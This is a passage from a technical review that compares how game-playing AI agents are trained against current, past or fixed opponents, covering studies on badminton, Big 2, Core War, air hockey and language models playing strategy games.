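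The study explains the collapse as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised agents, but their strategies can't be an equilibrium of the game itself. In a symmetric game where one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. Pink lost almost four games in five to a player that moved at random.

The explanation could hold for the agents' training rewards, which were not zero-sum. An agent received 0.1 for each tile it gained, 0.5 for each tile it locked, and 1 for winning or −1 for losing. Locking 20 tiles was worth ten times as much as winning, and both agents could collect that reward in the same game, so both could have earned more without getting better at winning. In one run, the researcher removed the reward for winning and kept the random player in 20% of games, and Pink still beat the random player 87.1% of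 the time. The rewards for tiles and locks therefore did not always conflict with winning.

Other faults produced equally low scores. An early version with five implementation errors won 26.8% of games against the random player after 84,000 training games. Two later runs kept the random player in 20% of training games, but each left out another part of the method. Pink won 12.6% of its test games without rescaled inputs and 9.6% without the usual method of crediting early moves for later rewards. Overfitting is therefore not the only cause of low scores against the random player, and training against that player is not enough to prevent them.

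Pink's win rate in training was not a consistent sign of trouble either. In the run without rescaled inputs, Pink was winning 97% to 100% of its recent training games by game 8,400. In the ten runs with the random player, its overall training win rate averaged 58%. If that average includes games against the random player, they may account for most of the excess over 50%. Winning 50% of games against Green and 77% against the random player would give 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 77% = 55%.

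The study reports no match between the agent from game 12,000 and the same agent from game 8,000. Such a match would have helped to separate these explanations, because an agent that had overfitted to Green's current play might still beat its earlier version, whereas one that had become worse at the game in general would lose.

### Older opponents in badminton

In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play badminton rallies in a physics simulation. An agent chooses where to intercept the incoming shuttle. When hitting, it chooses the direction, angle and speed of the shot and where to move afterwards. Each training game is one rally, and agents are rewarded only for its outcome.

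For the first 3 million steps, 95% of the opponents were snapshots, with a strong preference for recent ones, and 5% were scripted players. The pool held six snapshots, and Ding saved a new one every 2,000 steps. If the six were always the newest, they covered only about 12,000 steps, or six rounds of learning, and probably played very alike. The agents' ratings stopped improving near 3 million steps. Ding suggests the agents may have overfitted to a narrow range of recent styles.

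Ding then continued training in two ways from the same point, with five random seeds. One branch kept the same rule for choosing opponents. The other drew 70% of its opponents from older snapshots, which Ding calls historical anchors, 15% from recent snapshots, 5% from the newest snapshot and 10% from the scripted players. Anchor weights rose linearly with recency, so with ten anchors the oldest would get about 2% of the anchor games and the newest 18%.

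The branch with recent opponents stayed roughly level after 3 million steps, while the one with historical anchors kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Results varied between seeds, but the two branches' average ratings clearly differed.

The branch with anchors did better despite a slightly lower historical-opponent ratio. Ding lists only snapshots and scripted players as opponents, so h was 0.90 in that branch and 0.95 in the one with recent opponents. The anchors made the snapshots older and more varied, which should matter more than their share according to the spinning-top argument in the AlphaStar section. But the share of scripted players also doubled, from 5% to 10%. Scripted players can punish weaknesses that none of the snapshots exploit, so they may account for some of the gain. Ding did not train a branch that changed only the snapshots or only the share of scripted players.

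The ratings also come from matches against snapshots from the training runs. Ding fitted an Elo-style scale to matches within each branch and linked the two branches through a shared set of fixed opponents. Agents that had trained against older snapshots had already practised against many of the snapshots used in the rating matches, or similar ones. Their higher ratings may therefore partly reflect better memory of old opponents. That would still be a benefit, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against unfamiliar players.

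Ding's more detailed results come from a single training run. Thirty snapshots, one saved every 200,000 steps, served as opponents, and each pairing played 200 rallies. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but a version could do well against recent opponents and still lose to an older style. After the switch at 3 million steps, the agent won most of its rallies against many of the earlier snapshots. A win rate near 50% over 200 rallies is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single pairing.

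Ding did not test the agents against people or against agents from other projects. He compared their play with records of 4,055 professional rallies and found that the shots landed in similar areas but the rallies were shorter. This comparison tests how realistic the play looks, not how strong it is.

Another test kept the opponents but changed the physics. The agent from step 6 million beat its version from step 3 million in 86.5% of 1,000 rallies under the training conditions. With 20% less air drag on the shuttle, it won 54.0%, and with a reaction time 0.05 seconds longer, 60.3%. Much of the agent's improvement in the second half of training therefore depended on the exact training conditions. Ding did not run this test on the branch with recent opponents, so it is unclear whether a broader pool makes an agent more or less sensitive to such changes.

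### Big 2 and the dilution argument

The Big 2 results seem to point the other way. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) compared training against the current policy, against snapshots, and against a single scripted bot. In Big 2, four players start with 13 cards each and take turns either beating the last combination played or passing. The first to get rid of all their cards wins, so equally skilled players would each win 25% of games on average.

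Patwa ran the comparison with two learning algorithms. One was PPO, which most of the systems in earlier sections use. The other, Monte Carlo Q, learns to predict the final score that will follow each possible move, then plays the move with the best predicted score. Each agent trained for 320,000 games, which took between 7 and 13 hours on a laptop.

For testing, each agent played 1,000 games against three copies of a random, greedy or smart bot. The random bot picks any legal move, and the greedy bot plays its weakest legal combination. The smart bot follows more careful rules, such as saving its highest cards and not breaking up good combinations.

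| Algorithm | Training opponents | Wins against random bot | Wins against greedy bot | Wins against smart bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Snapshots | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart bot only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Snapshots | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart bot only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

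Training against the current policy gave the best result in every column. With Monte Carlo Q, even training against only the smart bot beat training against snapshots.

Patwa's explanation is that old snapshots dilute the learning signal. The current policy is always about as strong as the learner, so games against it expose mistakes the learner still makes. An old snapshot often plays in ways the learner already knows how to beat, so the learner gains little from games that use up part of the training budget. The earlier calculation from Elo's formula fits this explanation.

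Patwa limits the claim to short training runs and writes that a more varied pool may make agents more robust over longer ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Patwa advises caution about small differences. Under PPO, current-policy and snapshot training differ by 1.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points. Two equally strong agents could easily differ by up to four points against the greedy or smart bot in 1,000 games each. Because the PPO gaps all favor the same method, luck in the test games probably doesn't fully explain them, but luck in training could. Under Monte Carlo Q, the gaps of 5.1 and 6.1 points against the random and greedy bots are larger than test luck would normally produce, but the lead of the agents trained only against the smart bot, at most 2.6 points, is within that range.

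The agents trained against snapshots also got less training data, because frozen opponents supply none, as in the drone game. If each of the three other seats goes to a snapshot with probability h, and the current policy learns from every seat it fills, an average game provides data from 4 − 3h seats, which is four at h = 0, 2.5 at h = 0.5, and one at h = 1. Patwa does not give the share of snapshots, so h and the size of the reduction in data are unknown.

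The disadvantage could be large. A game of Big 2 takes about 75 decisions in random play, so a batch of 64 games yields about 4,800 decisions if all four seats learn and 1,200 if only one does. PPO updates the network once for every 256 decisions in each pass over the batch, so a learner in one seat would also make only a quarter as many updates. Training against snapshots could then have produced weaker agents even if each decision was just as useful for learning. But this may not be the full explanation, because Tang and colleagues gave each role the same amount of experience in their drone game, and self-play still had the best average results.

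### Randomness as an alternative to past opponents

Patwa's PPO agents may also have needed past opponents less because they trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. Without the bonus, the agents often put more than 90% probability on a single move. A moderate bonus raised win rates against each bot by 5 to 7 points, about twice the largest gain from training against the current policy instead of snapshots. Doubling the bonus erased more than half of that improvement.

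An entropy bonus pulls a policy toward giving every move the same probability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that pull would counteract the learner's spiral away from uniform play without old opponents. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training with no frozen opponents in three small games, including a biased version of rock-paper-scissors and a simple form of poker. Exploitability was calculated exactly over 24 runs per method, and every method reached a low value.

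The bonus works less well when most moves are bad. In one of Maidment and colleagues' variants, an agent has to walk across a grid to a rock, paper or scissors square, and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. A strong bonus for random moves made agents forfeit, and once it was weak enough for them to reach the squares, they settled close to a single move. Their alternative, a pull toward a running average of past weights, held up less well than snapshots in the fighting game. The average also uses the agent's history, since it keeps a trace of earlier strategies and gradually drops moves that the agent has stopped using.

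The entropy bonus cannot explain all of the Big 2 result. Monte Carlo Q has no such bonus, only random moves that become rarer during training, and it too did best against the current policy. Big 2 also has four players, so the theory for two-player zero-sum games does not show whether its training would cycle in the same way.

### Training length, pool design and choice of test

A comparison of the mixtures shows how little the experiments have in common.

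| Game | Training set-up | Current opponent | Snapshots (h) | Outside opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Painting | With random player | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Badminton | Recent snapshots | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Badminton | Mostly older snapshots | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Big 2 | Current policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Big 2 | Snapshots | Not stated | Not stated | 0% |

Only the Big 2 experiment compares training against the current policy with training against snapshots. Ding never trained against the current policy, so the badminton results cannot show whether old snapshots are better than self-play. They show only that a broad pool did better than a narrow one, which is consistent with Patwa's claim that both are worse than the current policy. The painting game tests neither claim.

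Patwa suggests that snapshots did badly because the training run was short, but length alone doesn't explain why the three results differ. The painting agent collapsed within 3 million steps, and the badminton agents stalled at about the same point. Based on the number of decisions per game in random play, 320,000 games of Big 2 contain about 24 million decisions. Steps in different games are not equivalent, and Big 2 may be slower to learn because it hides most of the cards and gives a reward only at the end. Still, the problems that snapshots are meant to solve can appear early.

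When old opponents enter training may matter more. Ding added them after 3 million steps, when the agents had stopped improving against recent ones. Patwa's agents started from scratch, so their early snapshots would have played almost at random. Training against such opponents wastes time, as it did with the humanoid wrestlers that fell over by themselves. Dropping these snapshots from the pool, or training against the current policy first and adding snapshots later, would test whether dilution comes from old opponents in general or only from the weakest ones.

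Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) found in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* that the order of opponents mattered in Gin Rummy, a two-player card game. Training against a pool of the agent's past versions with no schedule broke down after about 10 million steps, so longer training does not guarantee that such a pool will help. Their more stable schedule began with random opponents, moved on to a growing pool of past versions, and then added self-play. Weighting the past versions by how often the learner lost to them made little difference.

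Kelidari and colleagues also limited the damage from late declines by saving an agent every million steps and keeping the best one. Across nine runs, the best version won on average 2.5 percentage points more games than the last, and at most 5.2 points more. In the painting game, the same practice would have preserved the agent that won 73.5% of its games against the random player. But picking the best version requires a test that training does not distort. For Gin Rummy, Kelidari and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert and never trained against it. They did use it to choose which version to keep, so the chosen agent's win rate against it slightly overstates the agent's strength.

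The expert beat every trained agent in 70% to 99% of games, although the agents beat a random player more than 99% of the time. Win rates against the random player did not separate good agents from mediocre ones. Two agents with opposite styles, one rewarded for ending hands early and the other for holding out for a bigger score, won 99.4% and 98.3% of games against it.

Scores against a random opponent can even rank agents in the wrong order. McDonald and colleagues trained some fighting agents with no delay between choosing and making a move, and others with a delay of 12 frames. The agents with no delay scored higher against the random player but failed badly against an opponent that stood still, which the delayed agents beat almost every time. The two groups played under different conditions, but testing only against the random player would have missed this failure. In the painting game,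 a poor result against the random player is therefore a useful warning, since no competent agent should lose to it, but a high score is weak evidence of robustness.

Patwa's three bots are better test opponents, and they were held out for agents trained by self-play or against snapshots. However, results against the bots measure general skill, whereas old snapshots are usually kept to prevent forgetting and hidden weaknesses. Patwa reports no matches between an agent and its own earlier versions, and no adversaries trained to beat the final agents. In AlphaStar, past opponents did far more to reduce forgetting than to raise the agent's rating, so a test like Patwa's would have missed most of their benefit. Patwa names matches between independently trained agents as a next step, because they might reveal weaknesses that the bots do not.

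## Core War programs trained against one or many predecessors

Unlike the Big 2 experiment, a study of the programming game Core War tested its programs against both their own predecessors and unfamiliar opponents. It repeated its main experiment 96 times per setting, while most of the studies so far used five runs or fewer.

In Core War, which D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created in 1984, players write short programs called warriors in a simple assembly language. Two or more warriors share a circular block of memory and take turns executing instructions. A warrior wins by crashing all the others, usually by overwriting their code with invalid instructions. Players compare the three common strategies to rock, paper and scissors. Bombers (rock) write invalid instructions at regular intervals without looking for the enemy, replicators (paper) fill the memory with copies of themselves, and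 scanners (scissors) locate an opponent before attacking. Each tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third, so cycles among strategies are likely.

### Evolution over code

*Digital Red Queen*, a study Sakana AI published with MIT in January 2026, uses a language model to write warriors. Each run starts with a human-written warrior. The first round searches for a program that beats it, and the best program found becomes the first champion. Each later round searches for a program that does well against the last K warriors in this line. Champions stay fixed after their round ends.

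Within a round, the program keeps a grid of candidate warriors, sorted by how many parallel processes each one starts and how much memory it touches. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites candidates from the grid or writes new ones, and each cell keeps only its best warrior. The grid preserves different styles. When the researchers replaced it with a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

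The Core War experiments use evolutionary search over code and train no neural network, including the language model. Every opponent is frozen, so the historical-opponent ratio h is always 1, apart from the human-written warrior at the start. K changes the number and age of the frozen opponents but not their share of training games.

A neural network may overwrite an old strategy while learning a new one, but each round of this search starts with all earlier champions in the grid, whatever the value of K. The search can therefore return to an old strategy even when it no longer faces the opponents that strategy was good against.

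At each time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward equally. In a battle between two, the total reward is 2, so a warrior that crashes its opponent a quarter of the way through scores 1.75 and the opponent 0.25. During a run, the new warrior fights all its chosen predecessors at once in the same memory, and they also attack one another. A warrior can therefore score well by outlasting its predecessors, even if it couldn't beat each of them one-on-one.

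### Specialists against a single program

The researchers first ran the search for one round, with 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the 294 resulting specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied 96.3%, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. This gap measures how much the specialists overfit to the one opponent each was trained against.

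The number is approximate, because the 96.3% counts a human warrior as beaten or tied if any specialist beat or tied it. Each specialist beat or tied about 82 human warriors, so each human warrior lost to or tied with about 82 specialists on average, and the one evolved against it may not have been among them. At most 96.3% of specialists can have beaten or tied their own target, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar opponents is at most about 70 percentage points.

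The specialists also started out as weak general players. A warrior that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. Although the 27.9% includes ties, training against one opponent probably improved results against the others too. To show overfitting in the strict sense, where results against other opponents fall, researchers would need to test the same specialist at several points in its search.

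### One, three or ten predecessors

For the longer runs, the researchers chose 96 varied human warriors as starting points and set K to 1, 3 or 10. They then played each champion one-on-one against 317 human warriors and recorded the share it beat or tied, which they call its generality.

Almost all of these opponents were held out. If a run's starting warrior was among the 317, it could change the score by only 0.3 percentage points. The language model may have seen some published warriors in its own training, but the 1.7% result suggests this helped little. The 317 came from two public collections, and Core War UK mentions an archive of more than 4,000 programs, so the test covers only part of what people have written.

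Average generality rose over the rounds at all three values of K, including K = 1, where each new warrior faced only the previous champion. One program that the researchers chose as an example of strong performance beat 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%.

The researchers also counted cycles of three champions from the same run. The total across all runs was 77% lower at K = 10 than at K = 1. The search tests a new champion against the one from two rounds earlier at K = 10 but not at K = 1, where that older champion may beat it.

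The cycle count measures results among a run's own champions, and at K = 10 the later champions trained against most of the earlier ones. Generality measures results against opponents that the champions had never met. The runs with K = 1 gained generality despite having far more cycles, so reducing cycles and gaining generality are separate effects. In the spinning-top picture, a line of warriors can keep circling among styles while its skill rises.

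Two features of the experiment make it harder to apply the K = 1 result to other systems. First, the grid still held all earlier champions, so they influenced the search even when only one served as an opponent. A neural network trained against its latest copy doesn't keep earlier versions in this way. Second, each round added more search, and the single-opponent baseline lasted only one round. Running that baseline for as many rounds would show how much of the rise came from changing opponents and how much from searching for longer.

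### Why each new champion counts for less

When the pool keeps every warrior, the newest champion's share of it shrinks each round, from one of two opponents in round 2 to one of ten in round 10. If the history is limited, the share stops shrinking once the pool is full.

| Round | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
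| 10 | 100% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 33% | 10% | 2% |

The table gives the newest champion's share of the opponents. These shares are not exact weights, because all the opponents fight in one battle. If each opponent counted equally, a warrior that averages m against n opponents and scores r against a new one would have its average change by (r − m)/(n + 1). The search target therefore changes less and less as opponents are added. The researchers found that champions' behaviour also changed less from round to round as runs went on, and they attribute part of the slowdown to this effect.

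In a uniform pool, each new opponent has less influence on the search as the pool grows. This stops any newcomer from pulling the search all the way round a cycle, which is also why the average in fictitious play settles down. But the search then has less need to respond to a late newcomer that exposes a real weakness. In a pool of ten, a gain of 0.1 against each of nine old opponents outweighs a loss of 0.8 against the newest one.

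Limiting the pool to the recent half of the history, as in some of the sumo experiments, only slows the decline in the newest checkpoint's share of games, because that half keeps growing. Rho and colleagues prevent the decline by keeping the newest checkpoint's share fixed.

*Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) describes a similar variant called geometric fictitious play, in which a player gives recent observations of the opponent more weight than old ones. If the latest observation always counts for 10%, one made 20 rounds earlier counts for about 1.2%. The player's estimate of the opponent's strategy stays responsive but can keep moving indefinitely, like the ten-response pool in rock-paper-scissors. The paper's own method adjusts the weight according to how the opponent plays.

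Another solution is to give more weight to the opponent that is hardest to beat. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used language models to evolve programs for a simulated capture-the-flag game between teams of three boats. Their method adds each new champion to the opponent pool, then doubles the weight of the opponent against which that champion has its lowest win rate. If ten opponents start at 10% each, the hardest rises to 20% and the others fall to 8.9%. Three doublings in a row would raise one opponent from 10% to 80%, so one hard opponent could determine most of the score, much as under strongly prioritised sampling.

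Li and colleagues compared their method with two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, that kept a fixed set of opponents. Each method ran three times with each of two language models. The final programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents, five from training and five held out. Below, the win rates against the training opponents are calculated from the overall and held-out rates they report.

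| Method | Language model | Wins against training opponents | Wins against held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 31% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78% | 53% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45% | 26% |

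With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better against the training opponents and far worse against the others, as expected if it had overfitted to its fixed set. The difference could also have causes other than the growing pool. Li and colleagues tested promising programs in many more games before accepting them as champions. In preliminary experiments, scores from three games per opponent had almost no relation to scores from 20 to 40 games, so a method that relies on short tests may often keep the wrong program. The methods also used different amounts of computation, although they had the same number of search steps. Li and colleagues tested their method with each part removed in turn, but they ran each version only once, and results with the same settings varied considerably between runs.

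### Different code, similar behaviour

The 96 Core War runs started from different warriors and never exchanged programs, yet their champions came to behave more alike. The researchers scored each champion against every unseen human-written warrior, and the variance of these scores between runs fell over the rounds. They also converted each program's source code into a list of numbers that represents the text, and the variance of those numbers between runs stayed about the same. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

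The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Their fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the lasting variety in the code may be superficial, since names and comments have no effect on a battle. But a simple linear model could predict about 45% of the variation in generality from the same lists of numbers, so the code did carry information about behaviour.

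The result means that counting the distinct programs in an opponent pool can overstate how diverse their strategies are. Champions from separate runs may add fewer new styles than expected from their code, and matches between runs become a weaker test as the runs converge.

All 96 runs used the same language model, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's habits. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, used the released code to run four searches in parallel. After each round, each search sent its champion to the others, where it joined the opponent pool and also entered the grid if its cell was empty. When all four searches used the same language model, between 9% and 35% of the incoming champions landed in empty cells, depending on the model. With four different models, 42% to 48% did. Different models therefore supplied styles that copies of one model did not.

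Donaghy and Rastogi then compared generality against held-out human warriors, with the same total number of language-model calls in every set-up.

| Language model | Four different models | Four copies of the same model | Single search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 53.8% | 65.0% |

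The mixed group did best for every model, but most of the gaps are small compared with the differences between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mixed group led the same-model group by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11 points. Only the 16-point gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly exceeds the spread. Four copies of the same model did worse than a single search in two of the four cases, so adding frozen opponents from the same source did not reliably help. Incoming champions could also enter the grid, so the mixed group may have gained from new programs to rewrite as well as new opponents to beat.

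## Agents trained only against a fixed opponent

Some neural networks and language models train against one opponent that never changes, like the Core War specialists that evolved against a single human-written warrior. If the opponent is an old copy of the learner, the historical-opponent ratio h is 1 and the pool holds a single snapshot. If the opponent comes from outside, such as a scripted bot, h is 0. In both cases the learner meets only one style of play, however long it trains.

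### How one opponent narrows the game

A fixed opponent keeps the learning problem stable but limits the situations the learner sees. At first the learner plays almost at random, so games vary widely. Once it finds a sequence of moves that wins, reinforcement learning makes those moves more likely. The opponent's policy doesn't change, so it responds as before, and the next games pass through nearly the same positions. The learner soon gets most of its data from a small part of the game.

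Suppose each player makes five moves, and the opponent always gives the same answer in the same position. If the learner departs from its favourite line on 10% of its moves, 59% of games still follow that line throughout. If the opponent instead chose at random between two replies each turn, even a learner that always followed one plan would face 32 possible sequences of replies.

The learner plays worse in positions outside its favourite line of play because it gets little practice in them and because updates that improve that line can worsen its play elsewhere. It doesn't lose training games because of this weakness, so the weakness goes unnoticed until a new opponent takes the game into those positions.

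Patwa hypothesised that in Big 2, a deterministic bot keeps steering games toward the situations its rules favour and also narrows the choice of legal moves. Patwa did not test this directly.

An agent trained against a fixed opponent may lose to unfamiliar opponents because it has overfitted, or because the training opponent was too weak to teach it much. Results against the training opponent help to distinguish these causes, since an overfitted agent should beat that opponent by more than a broadly trained agent does. In Big 2, agents trained only against the smart bot did worse than self-play agents even against the smart bot, which suggests general weakness.

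### Air hockey against one baseline player

Simulated air hockey provides a clear case of specialisation. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control a robot arm for a 2023 competition whose organisers supplied a baseline player. One agent trained only against the baseline. Another, with the same settings, trained against a pool that started with the baseline and gained a snapshot of the agent every 1,000 episodes. Once the pool reached its limit of 25 opponents, each new snapshot replaced a random member. The opponents in the pool were also frozen, so the experiment compares training against one frozen opponent with training against many.

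| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-only agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-only agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The agent that lost so heavily to the self-play agent had beaten the baseline by more than twice as much, so general weakness cannot explain these results. But the baseline's weakness probably contributed. It scored about once in ten matches against the finished agent, so the agent had little practice against dangerous shots.

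The baseline-only agent earned much higher rewards during training than the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent was better. The self-play agent's reward stayed level for most of its training, but Orsula noticed that its play kept improving.

Orsula had hoped that the learning algorithm, DreamerV3, would prevent overfitting. DreamerV3 builds a model of the game and trains the agent on sequences of play that the model generates. Random variation in these sequences might have prepared the agent for new opponents, but it did not. The model learns from real games how an opponent moves, so an agent that has met only the baseline presumably practises against imitations of it.

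The comparison has one agent per method and no third opponent. It shows that the baseline-only agent was narrow, but gives less evidence of how the self-play agent would do against other styles.

### An old copy as the only opponent

*From static to adaptive*, a 2025 paper in a student journal, tested training against a single frozen copy in one game, in which two teams of two spacecraft fight over a landing pad. One craft on each team tries to stay near the pad, and the other shoots at or rams the opposing team. All the teams first had the same basic training, about 24 hours per craft. Two of them then trained against each other for 21 million steps, while a third trained for just as long against a fourth, which stayed frozen.

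One of the two teams that had learned together then played the team trained against the frozen opponent at five points in training. The first team's average reward, measured as its lead over the other team, rose from −45 at the start to 494 at the end. The paper's discussion gives the average as 365, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Maps of the craft's positions match the narrowing argument. After basic training, both teams flew similar diagonal paths to the pad. By the end, the two craft trained against the frozen team followed almost the same path, straight down and then across, while their opponents used a wider range of approaches. The craft trained to hold the pad against the frozen team also never learned to rush toward the pad or dodge attacks.

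These results look more like the effect of a weak opponent than of overfitting. The frozen team had only basic training, so it probably did little to exploit a predictable path. The paper reports no matches between the co-trained team and the frozen one, which would have shown whether the third team had gained a special advantage against the frozen team. It does report that the third team's attacker's aim kept getting worse in the test matches, but its targets were also getting better at flying, so it may not have forgotten how to aim.

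Like the painting agent that collapsed against a random player, the co-trained teams learned without historical opponents. They showed no such collapse, but the only unfamiliar opponent they faced was the team trained against a frozen opponent, and that team may have been too weak to reveal one.

### Expert opponents for language models

A weak opponent cannot be the explanation if the fixed opponent is an expert. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on either Tic-Tac-Toe or Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. For each game, it compared self-play, in which the model plays both sides, with training against a fixed expert. The Tic-Tac-Toe expert was a search program that ran 100 simulations before each move, and the poker expert played a Nash equilibrium.

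In testing, each model played six games, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Scores run from 0, the worst performance observed, to 100, the best theoretically possible. For the competitive games, the figures below average the scores for playing first and second.

| Test game | Trained on Tic-Tac-Toe: self-play | Trained on Tic-Tac-Toe: fixed expert | Trained on Kuhn poker: self-play | Trained on Kuhn poker: fixed expert |
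|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Leduc hold'em | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

Training against the search program raised the Tic-Tac-Toe score by 11 points and lowered the scores in four of the other five games. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, but they tested Tic-Tac-Toe only against the training opponent and a stronger version of the same program that runs 1,000 simulations. The results therefore show that the model's skill carried over less well to other games, but not how it would do against a Tic-Tac-Toe player with a different style.

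The model trained against the poker expert did slightly worse than the self-play model even in Kuhn poker, and it scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this strategic mode collapse. The zeros suggest that the model no longer made sensible or even valid moves in those games, which is a more basic failure than learning a strategy that suits one opponent.

An equilibrium strategy can be a poor training opponent because many different replies earn the same result against it. In Kuhn poker, a player who moves first with the lowest card loses one chip on average against this strategy, whether they bluff or check. The learner therefore has no reason to prefer either, just as it would have no reason to prefer any move against a uniform pool in rock-paper-scissors. The training also rewarded short answers with up to 0.5 points per turn, in a game where a player can win at most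 two chips. With little to learn from the game, the model may have learned mainly to be brief, which could have ruined its play elsewhere.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a random player and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. It tested the trained agents on other games and on general reasoning problems, such as mathematics questions. Training against the random player did not help. Training against the language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off and were smaller than those from self-play.

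Liu and colleagues also point to win rates during training. The model trained against Gemini won 0% of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the first model's rising win rate as exploitation of a fixed opponent and the self-play model's steady rate as a sign of continued learning.

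These win rates could rise through either overfitting to the fixed opponent or real improvement. The self-play win rate is also ambiguous. If the model won 51.7% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier throughout training, and there were no cycles, it would beat its starting version about 84% of the time after 384 steps. But a 51.7% win rate is hard to tell from luck. The smaller gains on unfamiliar tests are better evidence for self-play.

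*Search Self-play* (2025) reports a similar advantage for language models trained to answer questions using search tools. One role writes questions and the other answers them. Training both roles together gave a higher average score on question-answering tests than training either one with the other fixed.

### Strategies written for one bot

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) made overfitting readable by keeping the network's weights fixed and changing only written advice, whereas in the last few experiments overfitting would be hidden in the weights. TextCraft is a strategy game that language models play through text, in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's command centre. Among its three basic units, marauders beat soldiers, soldiers beat strikers, and strikers beat marauders.

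A weaker model, the student, plays four games at a time against scripted bots. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reads the records of all the student's games so far and writes a new handbook of at most eight pieces of advice. The student receives the handbook in its prompt for the next four games.

Artiles and colleagues trained two students, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, against each of four bots alone and against all four in turn. They then tested each student in 80 games against eight language models it had not met in training. The tests used five maps, four of them new to the student. The table gives the number of games won out of 80.

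| Training opponent | Luna, after 12 training games | Luna, after 24 | Haiku, after 12 | Haiku, after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive bot | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| All four bots | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Rush bot | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| Economy bot | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Random bot | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

The Economy bot produced the clearest case of overfitting to a strategy. It builds only marauders, and Luna lost its first four training games to it. Luna's handbook then began recommending strikers, the unit that counters marauders, and Luna won the remaining 20 training games. In the test, Luna won only 23 of 80 games. 99% of the non-worker units it built were strikers, and 83% of its basic units' hits landed on enemy units they were badly matched against.

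The Defensive bot is just as narrow, since it builds only soldiers, but it produced Luna's best result after 24 games. The handbook recommended marauders, which counter soldiers, and some of the test opponents also relied on soldiers, including Claude Sonnet 5, which opened with soldiers in almost every game. Luna did better after training on this bot alone than on all four, so a single opponent can be a good choice if its habits resemble those of later opponents, though a designer would rarely know that in advance.

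Training against the Rush bot also went wrong, this time because the bot became too easy to beat. Luna won every training game from the fifth onward, so the handbook's author saw no new losses that might have exposed bad advice. Between the 12th and 24th games, the recommended maximum number of workers rose from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24, and Luna's wins in the test fell from 63 to 44.

These results come from one training run per student and training condition, and the two students responded differently. Haiku won four more games after 24 training games against the Economy bot than after training on all four bots, but chance alone could move a result over 80 games by about nine wins either way. The drop from 63 to 44 wins is larger than that, but another run might have produced a different handbook.

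Even weak bots were useful to learn from. In a separate test against Sonnet 5, Haiku won none of ten games using a handbook written from the rules alone, but 35 of 70 across seven handbooks written from games against the four bots.

### When the familiar opponent is the worse choice

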